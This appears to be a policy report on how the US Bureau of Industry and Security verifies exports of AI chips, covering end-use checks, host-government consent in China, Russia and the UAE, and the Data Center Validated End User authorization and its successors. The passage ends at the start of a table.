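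In the 2020 audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that specialists did not routinely screen unlicensed exports for restricted parties. The auditors' own search turned up more than 1,300 possible matches. BIS looked into 40 of these and found one potential violation, which it already knew about. The auditors also found nine exports to ineligible countries filed under the STA license exception after an electronic filter failed. The finding about restricted-party screening has become more relevant since BIS loosened its rules for the UAE, because BIS depends on this kind of screening for license-free shipments to approved companies there.

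The same auditors noted that BIS made no on-site reviews of exports under its original Validated End-User program in fiscal years 2015 to 2017, although it had the right to visit. That program, for approved companies in China and India, was the forerunner of the Data Center VEU.

Neither of the 2026 audits tested whether officers can find out who is using a chip over a network. That question will matter more under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November 2026 rule that requires overseas data centers to look into who owns and controls their customers.

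### What a favorable rating is worth

A favorable rating is fairly good evidence that an officer visited a real company and saw nothing that contradicted the paperwork, but weaker evidence that the company has not diverted anything. The auditors reported no favorable rating that they believed to be false, but they read only 25 of the 544 files and did not test the officers' observations.

The value of a favorable rating depends on how often companies that divert goods receive one. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 recipients divert goods, and that 90% of the honest recipients and half of the diverters pass a check. BIS would give favorable ratings to 855 honest companies and 25 diverters. The chance that a company with a favorable rating is a diverter would be about 3%, compared with 5% for all recipients before the check. If only a tenth of the diverters passed, the chance would be 0.6%. These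 numbers are invented, and the audits do not include real ones.

Some diverters try to pass inspections. In the Southeast Asian case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set out dummy servers for a Commerce Department post-shipment verification in December 2025 (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). An officer who only counted boxes and read labels might have been satisfied.

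Inspectors can confirm that chips are genuine and in the right place without learning how the owner will use them. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that US officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a data center in Malaysia. A count there could have been correct even though the chips were not yet in use.

If the file on an Emirati data center contained only the word "favorable", a supervisor could not tell whether the officer had inspected the site thoroughly or just walked through the building. The rating would mean much more if the file also showed which serial numbers the officer had read, how many machines were running and what the customer records contained.

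## Whose consent a check on foreign soil needs

The United States can attach rules to a chip and punish a company that breaks them, but its officers need permission to enter a building in another country. What they can see there depends first on who gives that permission.

### Rules that cross borders and powers that do not

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. A state can often regulate conduct abroad if the conduct has some connection to that state. BIS relies on the American origin of a chip, or of the technology behind it, when it applies the EAR in Abu Dhabi.

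A state's power to enforce its rules abroad is much narrower. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a treaty or international custom permits it. An officer who searches a server hall, seizes a machine or forces a manager to answer questions exercises that power. If US officers did this in the UAE without permission, they would violate Emirati sovereignty, even if the company they were investigating had sold its chips to China.

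An officer who comes by invitation and compels nobody avoids this problem, but governments can still object. Export Law Blog, commenting on a dispute with China over such visits, wondered why BIS had ever expected to carry out official inspections abroad, since most countries are "a little touchy" about foreign law enforcement officials on their soil.

### The host, the company and the promise made in advance

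The host state can give general consent by accepting an export control officer at an embassy and letting the officer visit companies, or it can decide on each visit separately. Because it may refuse a visit altogether, it may also delay one, turn down a particular site, or set conditions, such as sending its own officials along or putting some rooms off limits.

The company must also agree, unless local law obliges it to cooperate. Its managers control access to the site, its inventory and its customer records, so an officer who has the government's permission may still learn very little without their help.

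A company can also consent in advance, by promising to accept visits in return for American goods. Under an ordinary license, the US exporter holds the license and must pass its conditions on to the buyer. Under a validated end-user (VEU) authorization, including the Data Center VEU, the buyer makes the promise itself. If the company later refuses a visit, BIS can withdraw its permission without proving that any chips are missing. But the promise does not bind the host state or entitle an officer to enter by force.

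Requiring a visit in a license does not ensure that it happens. In a 2008 report, GAO counted 1,466 licenses that the Commerce Department had approved for exports of chip-making equipment and materials to China in fiscal years 2002 to 2007. Of these, 903 required the department to conduct a check after delivery. GAO found that such checks remained limited, though the department did not let it publish the number.

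In China, a company's consent to an inspection did not guarantee the government's. BIS introduced its original Validated End-User program there in June 2007, and in October it approved the first five companies, all of which had agreed to accept on-site reviews. That same month, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that Chinese companies could not host foreign governments for interviews or investigations about export controls without its permission. A company that had agreed to BIS reviews now needed the ministry's approval to host them.

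The ministry also asked BIS to approve no more companies until the two governments had settled the terms for reviews. GAO recommended suspending the program until then. The Commerce Department disagreed, arguing that it could conduct the reviews under an understanding it had reached with China in 2004. Reviews under that understanding required an official statement from the Chinese ministry about the end user, which the program's rules did not require companies to obtain. BIS asked to conduct one review this way, but the two governments postponed it.

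In *BIS Announces Full Implementation of the Validated End-User Program for China* (2009), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported agreement on procedures, 19 months after introducing the program. In a later notice, *Addition to the List of Validated End-Users*, it promised to inform the Chinese ministry whenever a review was warranted. BIS had obtained the companies' consent first and then had to negotiate for the Chinese government's.

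### Loss of supply in place of a warrant

BIS cannot compel a foreign ministry or company to admit its officers, but it can decide who receives American goods. Kenneth Juster, who then headed the bureau, said in a speech excerpted in Washington File's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004) that only countries that gave BIS the access it needed could expect more flexible licensing. He had made the same point about China a year earlier, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. wants more assurance of export compliance from China* (2003), saying that BIS could not base its licensing decisions on buyers' good faith without routine checks there.

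The threat of losing supply gives an owner a reason to allow a check, but unlike a warrant, it leaves the owner free to refuse and accept the loss. A company that has sold 500 servers to a smuggler may choose to lose its next order rather than let an officer count the machines. The threat is also weaker if the buyer can find another supplier or doubts that the United States would give up the sale.

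### China's 2004 understanding

US officials began making end-use checks in China after President Clinton's visit to Beijing in June 1998, and the Commerce Department later celebrated the hundredth. But China restricted the number and scope of the visits, and the two governments negotiated for years before they exchanged letters on an "end-use visit understanding" in April 2004. *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), an official summary, describes the understanding as procedures for visits and a mechanism for consulting on any other problems.

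Odessey (2004) reported in *Export Controls Aimed at China Facing Administration Opposition*, from a meeting at which Juster spoke, that the understanding allowed more than 20 high-priority visits. Successful visits would make a number of Chinese companies eligible for more licensed exports. By October 2004, according to Juster, US teams were visiting sites on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversion. That finding is less convincing because the governments had worked out the schedule in April, so some of the companies may have had months to prepare.

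The text of the understanding with China is classified, but the majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) described its main terms in a report critical of BIS. It permits only one full-time export control officer to make checks inside China. The United States must request a check within 180 days of shipment, whereas in other countries it can generally make one up to five years afterward. China must also accept each request. According to data the committee's staff obtained, more than 100 days can pass between a request and the visit, so a check requested on the last permitted day could take place more than nine months after shipment.

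From 2016 to 2021, US officers made an average of 55 checks a year in China, where about 4,000 licenses were active. The committee's majority quoted Steve Coonen, a former export control official at the Defense Department, who had called the agreement "an invitation for diversion". The majority wanted BIS to renegotiate the agreement or restrict exports further, and argued that a check should ideally happen within 24 hours of the request.

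China can therefore delay a visit or prevent it by declining the request. It is unclear from public descriptions of the understanding whether Chinese officials may attend a visit or put part of a site off limits. A written agreement can narrow access as well as secure it, because this one includes a 180-day limit that BIS does not face elsewhere.

### The two-step policy of October 2022

Despite the understanding, the Chinese government allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022, according to testimony by Axelrod (2023), then the assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement. BIS could put the unchecked companies on the Unverified List, but it had no set timetable for taking further action.

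On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) made a host government's sustained lack of cooperation with end-use checks a possible ground for adding a company to the Entity List. Foreign parties on the list may receive specified American goods only under a license. The bureau reasoned that a company it could not check might pose a significant risk even if the company had done nothing wrong.

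An accompanying memorandum set two time limits:

1. BIS requests a check. If the host government has not enabled it within 60 days, BIS may put the company on the Unverified List.
2. If another 60 days pass without a completed check, BIS may put the company on the Entity List.

Suppose BIS requests a check on January 1. The first 60-day period ends on March 2. If BIS lists the company as unverified that day, the second ends on May 1. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and the Treasury where appropriate, then decides by majority vote whether to add the company to the Entity List. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so if a government's actions put a company on the list, getting it off may be harder.

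Axelrod said BIS "may" take each step. The law firm Akin Gump read the memorandum more strictly, as a commitment to begin the listing process when each period ran out. Its *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* warned that a company could go from unlisted to the Entity List in little more than four months because its government had not cooperated. This is hard on the company, but it gives the company a strong reason to press its government to allow the visit. BIS has no comparable way to penalize the ministry.

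On the day it issued the policy, BIS put 31 Chinese parties on the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies. For parties already on the list because of their government, the second 60 days began at once. BIS also removed nine Chinese parties because it had verified their good faith. Those removals are hard to reconcile with Axelrod's statement that China had allowed no checks for two years, unless BIS had relied on other evidence.

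Over the following year, BIS completed more than 130 checks in China. The June 2026 audit also shows an increase, with the number of post-shipment verifications BIS approved for China and Hong Kong nearly quadrupling between fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Axelrod credited the policy. It probably helped, but China also lifted most of its COVID-19 travel restrictions within three months of the announcement, which would have made visits easier even without the policy.

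The threat depends on BIS's willingness to carry it out, and the May 2026 audit showed that few of the parties BIS had failed to verify ended up on the Unverified List. Some of those checks must have failed for reasons other than a government's refusal, but listing was clearly far from automatic.

### Russia, with little left to lose

BIS posted an export control attaché to Moscow in fiscal year 2004, so Russia once accepted the same kind of arrangement as China and the UAE. After October 2022, the new policy produced no such improvement there. BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). This implies that BIS could not complete the checks that would have cleared them.

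Russia had less reason than China to admit US officers. By October 2022, the United States was already refusing licenses for high-risk goods bound for Russia, so the Russian government had little American supply left to protect by allowing visits, and a Russian company added to the Entity List lost little more. The United States had already used its main sanction for other reasons and could not use it again to obtain visits.

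A country that refuses all visits can hide what happens on its own territory, but not necessarily the trade that supplies it, because BIS can still check companies in third countries whose governments want American technology.

### The terms in the UAE

The UAE has hosted a US export control attaché since at least 2004, when the officer worked from Abu Dhabi. In its July 2026 Federal Register rule, BIS praised the country's system for controlling imports, exports and transshipments of sensitive goods.

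The UAE has therefore consented to the officer's presence, but BIS cites no US–UAE agreement or Emirati law governing visits in its explanation of the rule. It also does not specify whether Emirati authorities must approve each visit, may attend, or can limit what the officer sees. The two governments may have unpublished written terms.

Without special terms, the officer works under the ordinary law on foreign officials. The Vienna conventions on diplomatic and consular relations require these officials to respect the host's laws, and let the host declare any of them unacceptable at any time without giving reasons. The UAE could therefore delay a visit, refuse access to a site, insist on attending or close off a room, and the officer would have no legal recourse. In practice, BIS chooses which shipment to check but arranges visits with host governments, so Emirati officials will often know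 about a visit beforehand.

The host government's consent and the company's are unusually hard to separate in the UAE. The country's national security adviser controls G42, so both consents may depend on the same small group of people. Since July 2026, Emirati government agencies have also been able to receive AI chips without a license. If an agency runs the chips in its own building, the host government is also the end user. A visit there may be easy to arrange while relations are good, but in a dispute the officer would have no independent company to appeal to.

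American companies give BIS another source of information. Microsoft, for example, runs data centers in the UAE but is subject to US legal process at home, so BIS can demand its export records without sending anyone to Abu Dhabi. Emirati officials cannot stop BIS from making that demand, though the records would not prove that a server is in its rack.

Emirati buyers have a strong reason to protect their supply, since a campus planned for 5 gigawatts will need chip deliveries for years. The November 2026 rule on remote access adds pressure on governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and consider responses such as import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, and a lower standing in the US export-control system. A government that blocked checks would invite suspicion, although refusing a visit does not prove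 evasion.

Whether the United States would carry out such a threat against the UAE is less certain. In the July rule, BIS called the country a close military and commercial partner and valued Emirati investments in the United States at over $1 trillion. The Emirati government knows that cutting off such a partner would harm the United States far more than listing an obscure trading company.

### What willing cooperation is worth

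There is a good argument that a visit yields more when the company cooperates than when officers rely on a contested right of entry. An officer who entered a data center by force would find thousands of similar machines and perhaps nobody willing to explain them. A helpful engineer can match serial numbers to invoices, show which machines are running and open the customer records. Even with a right of entry, an officer can only check records that the company has kept. When BIS designed the original Validated End-User program, it looked for companies with systems that could, for example, track customer orders, so that reviewers could verify customer lists. A Commerce Department official told GAO that such controls would give confidence in the usefulness of on-site reviews.

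This argument is strongest for honest operators, because consent works well for confirming that a willing company is complying. A company with something to hide is hard to catch this way. It can appear to cooperate, as the defendants in the Southeast Asian case allegedly did when they set out dummy servers for US officials, and it can stop cooperating if the officer asks for something that would expose a diversion.

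A refusal is useful evidence only if honest companies rarely refuse. Suppose that 5 of 100 data centers in a country have diverted chips. If the government blocks every visit, each site still has a 5% chance of having diverted chips. If the government allows visits, and three of the diverters and one honest company refuse, a site that refuses has a 75% chance. This is why BIS could learn so little about any one company from China's refusals before 2022, and why it should worry much more about a refusal by a single data center in the UAE, where the government accepts the officer's presence.

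## The Data Center Validated End User authorization of 2024

The Data Center Validated End User authorization (Data Center VEU) allowed a company to receive repeated deliveries of AI chips without a separate license for each one if it opened its site and records to US officials.

BIS created the authorization on October 2, 2024, in a rule titled *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024). The rule added data centers to the original Validated End-User program and renamed the older status the General VEU. It took effect the same day, without a public comment period.

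### Who could apply, and for what

The owner of a data center or a supplier that wanted to ship to it could apply. The US government could also nominate a company, which could decline.

Data centers were eligible in any country to which exports of advanced AI chips required a BIS license, including the UAE, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. An approval could cover chips, servers and anything else on BIS's control list that needed a license and was necessary for a data center. BIS excluded military items and goods it controls for missile-technology or crime-control reasons.

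Each approval applied to specific data centers, and the company could use the equipment only at its own facilities. It could move equipment within the country only to another of its approved sites, and it needed separate permission to send anything abroad. Moving a rack of servers to an unlisted building across the street would therefore have broken the terms, even if the same company still owned and ran them.

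The 2024 rule set no general limit on the number of chips. BIS expected about ten applications.

### How the four agencies decided

The End-User Review Committee, which Commerce chairs, decided who received the status. State, Defense and Energy also have seats, and other agencies join when appropriate. Under the committee's procedures, copied in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, it has 30 calendar days to decide after a complete application is circulated, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the applicant.

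The committee can grant the status only by a unanimous vote but can withdraw it by a majority, so, as with the Entity List, it is easier to restrict a company than to lift restrictions on it. An agency that disagrees with the result can take the dispute to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a higher interagency body, so a single "no" vote is not necessarily final.

The agencies considered the applicant's record on export controls, its relationships with American and foreign companies, and the need for a site visit before a decision. They also considered whether the applicant could guard against the "misuse and diversion of computing resources", which covers remote access as well as smuggling.

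If the committee agreed, BIS sent a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions, which it tailored to the risk. According to the Federal Register notice, a company might, for example, have to bar people working for certain countries or firms, admit US officials, or keep the computing power it sold to such customers below a set threshold. BIS's public list of validated end users has columns for items and sites but none for these other conditions, so outsiders would not have known everything an inspector was supposed to test.

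A company that failed to get the status was no worse off in law. It could still apply for ordinary licenses.

### What an applicant had to disclose

An application contained some information specific enough for an officer to disprove on a visit, along with plans whose quality an officer could only judge.

| What the company disclosed | Could an inspector test it later? |
|---|---|
| Address of every site where it would use the items | Yes, by going there |
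| Items it wanted, their specifications and why it needed them | The type of item, yes; the need is a matter of judgment |
| Ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures | Yes, mostly from company registers and contracts |
| Links to governments, armed forces and parties on US restricted lists | In part: a contract can disprove a denial, but no visit can prove that there are no links |
| Current and potential customers | Current ones, yes, from contracts, bills and access logs; potential ones, no |
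| Physical security, such as guards and round-the-clock monitoring | Yes, by walking through the site |
| Logical security, such as access rights, activity logs and checks on tenants' identity | Yes, with a specialist and access to the systems |
| Computing power required for each use | Yes, if the plan gives figures and the company keeps usage logs |
| Network architecture and service providers | Yes, by comparing the plans with equipment and contracts |
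| A plan to keep Chinese equipment and vendors out | Yes for whole machines, less easily for their parts |
| Export compliance program and staff training | Its existence, yes; whether staff would stop a bad sale, hardly |

The address and the customer list are probably the most useful of these to an inspector, because they show where the chips should be and who should be using them. But a company could leave customers off the list if the law forbade it to name them or in other "exceptional circumstances". An inspector would need to know about any omissions to avoid mistaking a partial list for a complete one.

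In its explanation of the rule, BIS described the supply-chain condition as a plan to keep out "prohibited" technology and vendors. The regulation itself was stricter and required a plan to keep out all equipment of Chinese origin and all Chinese vendors. The stricter version is easier to check, because an officer can often read the country of origin on a label, but harder to meet, because a data center contains thousands of cables, fans and power supplies as well as chips.

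The regulation treated everything in the application as a "continuing representation" of the facts, and the company had to report any material change promptly. Officers visiting a data center could therefore still check it against an old application. Suppose a data center declared 12 customers in October and an officer found an unreported thirteenth in its billing records the following March. If the change was material, the company would already have broken the terms of its authorization, and the officer would not have to prove that the new customer was a front for a Chinese company.

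### Reports and on-site reviews

An approved data center had to report to BIS twice a year, by July 15 and January 15. As appropriate, the reports were to include its current inventory of eligible items, when they had arrived and who had received them, how the data center was using its computing power, and who its customers were and what each used that computing power for. A server that arrived on January 2 might not appear in a report until July 15, more than six months later.

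Suppliers kept their own records. Before the first shipment, a supplier had to obtain written certification from the data center that it would follow the terms. The supplier also had to notify the data center in writing of what it was sending. Companies that reexported goods to the site from another foreign country had to report the quantities and values to BIS twice a year.

These records would have let BIS find some problems without sending anyone to Abu Dhabi. If suppliers' records showed deliveries of 20,000 chips and the data center's inventory showed 19,600, BIS could ask about the other 400. However, the rule did not expressly require serial numbers, so an owner might have replaced a new chip with an older one without changing the total.

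Every applicant had to agree in writing to on-site reviews by US officials to verify that it was meeting its conditions. BIS could also ask to see the records behind the certifications and reports, including at the site. This was a broad promise, but the rule did not specify how often officials would come, how much notice they would give, whether they could question customers, or who would settle a dispute over access to a room or a computer system.

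The right to visit is also worth little if BIS does not use it, as the 2020 audit found under the original program.

### The host government's assurance

After its dispute with China over on-site reviews, BIS wanted the host government involved before it approved a data center. The committee would consider whether the host country had given the United States assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. BIS told interested companies that their governments would need to approach the Commerce and State departments to give those assurances.

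These assurances appear in BIS's explanation of the rule but not in the regulation that follows it. The regulation directed the committee to consider the host country's export controls and its support for the international groups that coordinate such controls. BIS noted that assurances could also cover these matters.

The rule did not prescribe the assurance's wording or require either government to publish it. It also did not require the host to admit US officials, although the two governments could presumably have agreed on this. An inspector cannot check compliance with an assurance of safe and secure use unless it includes specific duties, such as allowing a visit within ten days or reporting any seizure of chips. Without such terms, the assurance's main value is political, because a host that later blocked a review would be breaking its own promise as well as the company's.

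### How the authorization differed from an end-use check

| | End-use check | Data Center VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One export transaction | One or more named data centers |
| Beginning | BIS selects a transaction | The committee approves the end user |
| Basis for comparison | License, invoice and shipping papers | Application, approval letter and half-yearly reports |
| Company's consent | Usually sought for the visit | Given in advance |
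| End | A rating | Revocation, or an end to the license requirement |
| Main penalty for the site | Watch list or Unverified List | Loss of the status |

In the invented Abu Dhabi example, the end-use check ended as unverified when the manager said the 80 missing servers were in a second building, which the officer could not enter. Under a Data Center VEU, that building would have had to be one of the company's approved sites, where the company had already agreed to admit US officials. If it was not approved, the manager's explanation would have been an admission that the company had broken the terms of its authorization. The officer could also have asked about all the controlled equipment at the site, whichever shipment it came in.

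BIS could still make end-use checks at an approved data center, and the same officer could visit for one of these checks or for a review under the authorization. The two kinds of visit differed in what the company had declared and promised beforehand.

The relationship could also end without any decision about the company. If BIS stopped requiring a license for an item in that country, or made it eligible for a license exception, the company was no longer bound by the conditions attached to that item, though BIS could still review records of earlier shipments. If an Emirati data center had held the status in July 2026 and then been added to the approved-entity list, it would probably have been freed from many of its conditions this way.

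### What the AI Diffusion Rule changed

BIS rewrote the authorization in January 2025, in the AI Diffusion Rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the new version divided validated data-center companies into two groups. A universal validated end user was a company from the United States or certain allied countries, and a single authorization would let it build data centers in any country not under an arms embargo. A national validated end user could come from any country not under an arms embargo, but could build only in specified locations. An American cloud company would have used the universal route to build in Abu Dhabi, while G42 would have used the national one.

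According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the detailed guidelines, a company with Universal status could install no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and a group of close allies, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. American companies with this status also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

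The 7% limit would have mattered for a project as large as Stargate UAE. If one American company owned all the chips in the first 200 megawatts, equal to about 253,000 H100s, it would have needed computing power equal to about 3.6 million H100s worldwide to stay within the limit. Such a limit is also hard to check from one site, because an officer in Abu Dhabi can count the chips there but needs the company's worldwide total to work out the percentage.

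The Diffusion Rule replaced many of the case-by-case conditions with common standards. Data centers had to meet the security level that the US government requires of cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year and make the attestation available to BIS. This would have given part of the inspector's job to private auditors, who could have tested computer systems that an export control officer might not understand.

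Other standards were more concrete:

- no windows in the areas that house the servers
- round-the-clock guard patrols, or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time
- an inventory when chips arrive, and a report to BIS within 30 days if any are lost, stolen or tampered with
- background checks on anyone allowed into the data center without an escort
- safeguards against the seizure of chips
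- verifiable procedures for disposing of old chips

An officer could check compliance with the ban on windows in a few minutes, but would find it much harder to assess the safeguards against seizure, especially if the host government was the party most likely to seize the chips.

The 2025 guidelines also made the reports more useful. Twice a year, companies had to account for their chips at each facility, including those they had bought but not installed and those they had lost, damaged, moved or resold. They had to explain any gap between deliveries and inventory in the report itself, whereas under the 2024 rule they might explain it later. Companies also had to keep records for five years and produce them if BIS asked, "whether through an end use check or otherwise".

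The guidelines gave the host government a more formal role by requiring an arrangement between it and the United States for a company on the national route. If either government canceled the arrangement, the United States could revoke the company's status and stop a universal validated end user from operating in that country under its own status. The UAE could therefore have put the whole system on its territory at risk by withdrawing, but it could not have kept the system going if the United States wanted to end it.

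### What remained in law

Most of the Diffusion Rule was due to apply from May 15, 2025. BIS had put off the main security standards until January 15, 2026, according to JD Supra (2025). Two days before the first deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

BIS decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule but did not repeal it. The bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew the draft in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was a rule that BIS had to submit to Congress.

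For about 18 months, the regulations contained conditions that BIS had announced it would ignore. Exporters were unsure which rules applied. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that on May 31, 2026, after questions from industry, BIS confirmed that an older license requirement for companies headquartered in China was still in force. The 2025 guidelines for data centers were still in the regulations in August.

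BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, through the same rule that introduced its controls on remote access, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is less clear whether the Data Center VEU authorization survived. An investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), reports that BIS removed the "Data Center VEU framework" from the section of the regulations that had contained it since 2024. This could mean that BIS abolished the authorization or that it removed only the version it wrote in 2025. BIS (2026) did not mention validated end users when it announced the rule. The 2025 limits are almost certainly gone, and the original authorization may well be gone too.

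### No data center is known to have received the status

No data center, in the UAE or elsewhere, is publicly known to have received Data Center VEU status. The list BIS published with the rule in October 2024 named only companies with General VEU status in China and India, as expected, since the new authorization began the same day. The procedures provide for BIS to publish changes to the list in the Federal Register, so an approval should have left a public record.

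The authorization had little time to attract users because BIS rewrote it after 15 weeks and renounced the new version four months later. The committee could in principle have approved a company within 30 days, but an applicant first had to prepare its security plans and persuade its government to negotiate with two US departments. A company considering an application in early 2025 would also have wondered whether the new administration would keep the program.

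Nobody is known to have tested the conditions of the Data Center VEU. They show what BIS thought it could ask of a data center, but not whether an Emirati company would have handed over its customer list or how a review would have gone.

### The loss of status by chip plants in China

The older General VEU program shows how the United States treats companies with such a status. In October 2024, its list included memory-chip plants belonging to two South Korean companies, Samsung in Xi'an and SK hynix in Wuxi. Each could receive almost any American item it needed to make memory chips, except equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is used to make the most advanced chips.

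BIS removed three facilities in China from the program, effective at the end of 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Two were the Samsung and SK hynix plants. Suppliers then needed licenses for goods they had previously sent the plants under the standing authorization. BIS had also announced removals from the program a year earlier, in a group of rules that included its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

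The regulations allowed the United States to revise, suspend or revoke a validated end user's status, in whole or in part, by a majority vote of the End-User Review Committee. BIS did not need the consent of the companies, China or South Korea, or proof that a company had diverted goods or refused a visit.

This power gives a company a reason to keep its promises, since BIS can act quickly when it finds a problem. But a company that has kept all of them can still lose its status if US policy toward its host country changes. Miller & Chevalier observe that the United States had mainly used export controls for national security, but increasingly used them as a tool of foreign policy in 2025 and early 2026. An owner planning a data center that will need new chips for ten years would have to consider that risk, as would a government deciding how much access to give US officials in return.

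### Burden, confidentiality and security

Companies had no formal chance to comment on the 2024 rule before it took effect. Industry's best-known objections came later and concerned the Diffusion Rule. Nvidia opposed that rule when BIS announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). BIS eventually took a similar view, saying the rule would "stymie American innovation", as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports. These complaints concerned a worldwide system of limits, so they are poor evidence of what data-center owners thought of the 2024 conditions.

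The 2024 conditions would still have been a burden. BIS estimated the paperwork at 29.4 minutes per submission, a figure it took from its general application system. That cannot be realistic for an application that includes a cybersecurity plan, a network description, a supply-chain plan and a customer list. BIS answered that companies would do this work once instead of seeking many individual licenses, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. This is a good argument for a site that expects deliveries every month, but an ordinary license might well be less trouble for one that plans a single large purchase.

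Confidentiality is a harder problem, because an Emirati operator would have had to tell a foreign government who its customers were and what they did with their computing power. Some of those customers might have been Emirati government agencies or competitors of American companies. The exception for legal prohibitions might have protected some names, but an ordinary confidentiality clause would not necessarily have qualified. The file would also have described the site's guards, access rules and network, which would have made it useful to anyone planning to break in.

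The security case for the conditions rests largely on remote access. A 2026 alert by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, explains that BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. Under the Data Center VEU, BIS could make limits on Chinese customers a condition of supply, two years before it wrote a general rule about them. It could also require usage records to help an officer check whether the data center kept to those limits.

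The main weakness of this case is that applying was voluntary. An owner who planned to rent chips secretly to a Chinese military supplier had little reason to offer BIS a customer list and regular access to the site. The owner would still have needed a license, though, and BIS could have attached similar conditions to it. In the UAE, BIS relied on individual licenses and, from July 2026, on the approved-entity list.

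## The licenses and approvals used in the UAE

From late 2023 until the approved-entity list took effect in July 2026, BIS licensed AI chips for the UAE deal by deal.

### Microsoft's licenses

Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 how much computing power BIS had licensed it to send to its Emirati data centers. Under the Biden administration, it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 model. In September 2025, the Trump administration licensed it to ship GB300 chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s.

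A license sets terms that an inspector can check. BIS's regulation *Issuance of licenses* limits each license to the items, uses and parties in the application, up to a stated quantity and value, and normally for four years. If the exporter obtained the license with a false statement, it is void from the start. An officer who found more servers at a site than BIS had licensed would have evidence of a violation without having to show that anyone had misused them.

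Unless a license condition forbids it, the recipient may change its address within the same country without anyone having to notify BIS, so a license does not automatically tie chips to one building. BIS has not published the conditions in Microsoft's licenses, so outsiders cannot tell whether they specify sites or give US officials access.

### The approvals for G42 and Humain

The two governments had discussed much larger numbers in May 2025. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reported a draft deal under which the UAE could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year through 2027. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the country.

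In October 2025, G42 was still waiting for its share of Nvidia chips, outside the deal that let a limited set of companies import them, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). A spokesperson argued that G42 had the protocols to both house and own such chips safely. Ownership matters to BIS because an American company such as Microsoft must answer for the servers it owns in an Emirati building, whereas if G42 owns them, BIS has to rely much more on the threat of cutting off supply.

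The Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain on November 19, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported that each company could receive computing power equal to 35,000 GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". If one GB300 is worth about two and a half H100s, each company's allowance is roughly a third of the computing power Epoch AI expects in the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. G42 would therefore have needed further permission to fill even the first phase with its own chips.

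The department has not published the requirements. Under the reporting requirement, each company presumably has to declare something to BIS, such as its inventory or customers, that an officer could compare with what is on site. The requirement does not by itself give the officer a right to enter. The quantity is also hard to verify because BIS set it in computing power. To check it by counting chips, an officer would need to know the model of every chip and how BIS converts between models.

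At a working group with Emirati officials on March 26, 2026, the United States committed to continued Emirati access to AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The United States also acknowledged progress on G42's Regulated Technology Environment, the company's system for controlling and monitoring its chips. The word "demonstrable" suggests that G42 has to prove its compliance to somebody, but the rule BIS issued less than four months later contains no procedure for doing so.

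### The rule of July 10, 2026

BIS announced the rule on July 10, 2026, and put it into effect the same day without asking for public comment. The rule removed the UAE from two country groups, one based on concerns about missile technology and the other on concerns about chemical and biological weapons. It also added the UAE to group A:5, whose members qualify for more license exceptions.

That move alone could have opened the whole country to AI chips. The regulations required a license for the strongest chips everywhere, but BIS was enforcing this only for certain country groups, which the UAE had just left. BIS therefore announced that it would keep enforcing the requirement in the UAE. For a second category of less powerful chips, it added the UAE to the regulation by name. The law firm Covington points out that the requirement for the strongest chips relied on text left over from the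 AI Diffusion Rule. BIS removed most of that rule in November 2026, so the requirement is presumably now based on other text.

BIS then made an exception for approved recipients. AI chips can ship without a license if the ultimate consignee (the final recipient) and all end users have the right approval in the new list, which BIS published in the Federal Register.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | License Exception STA | End date |
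|---|---|---|---|
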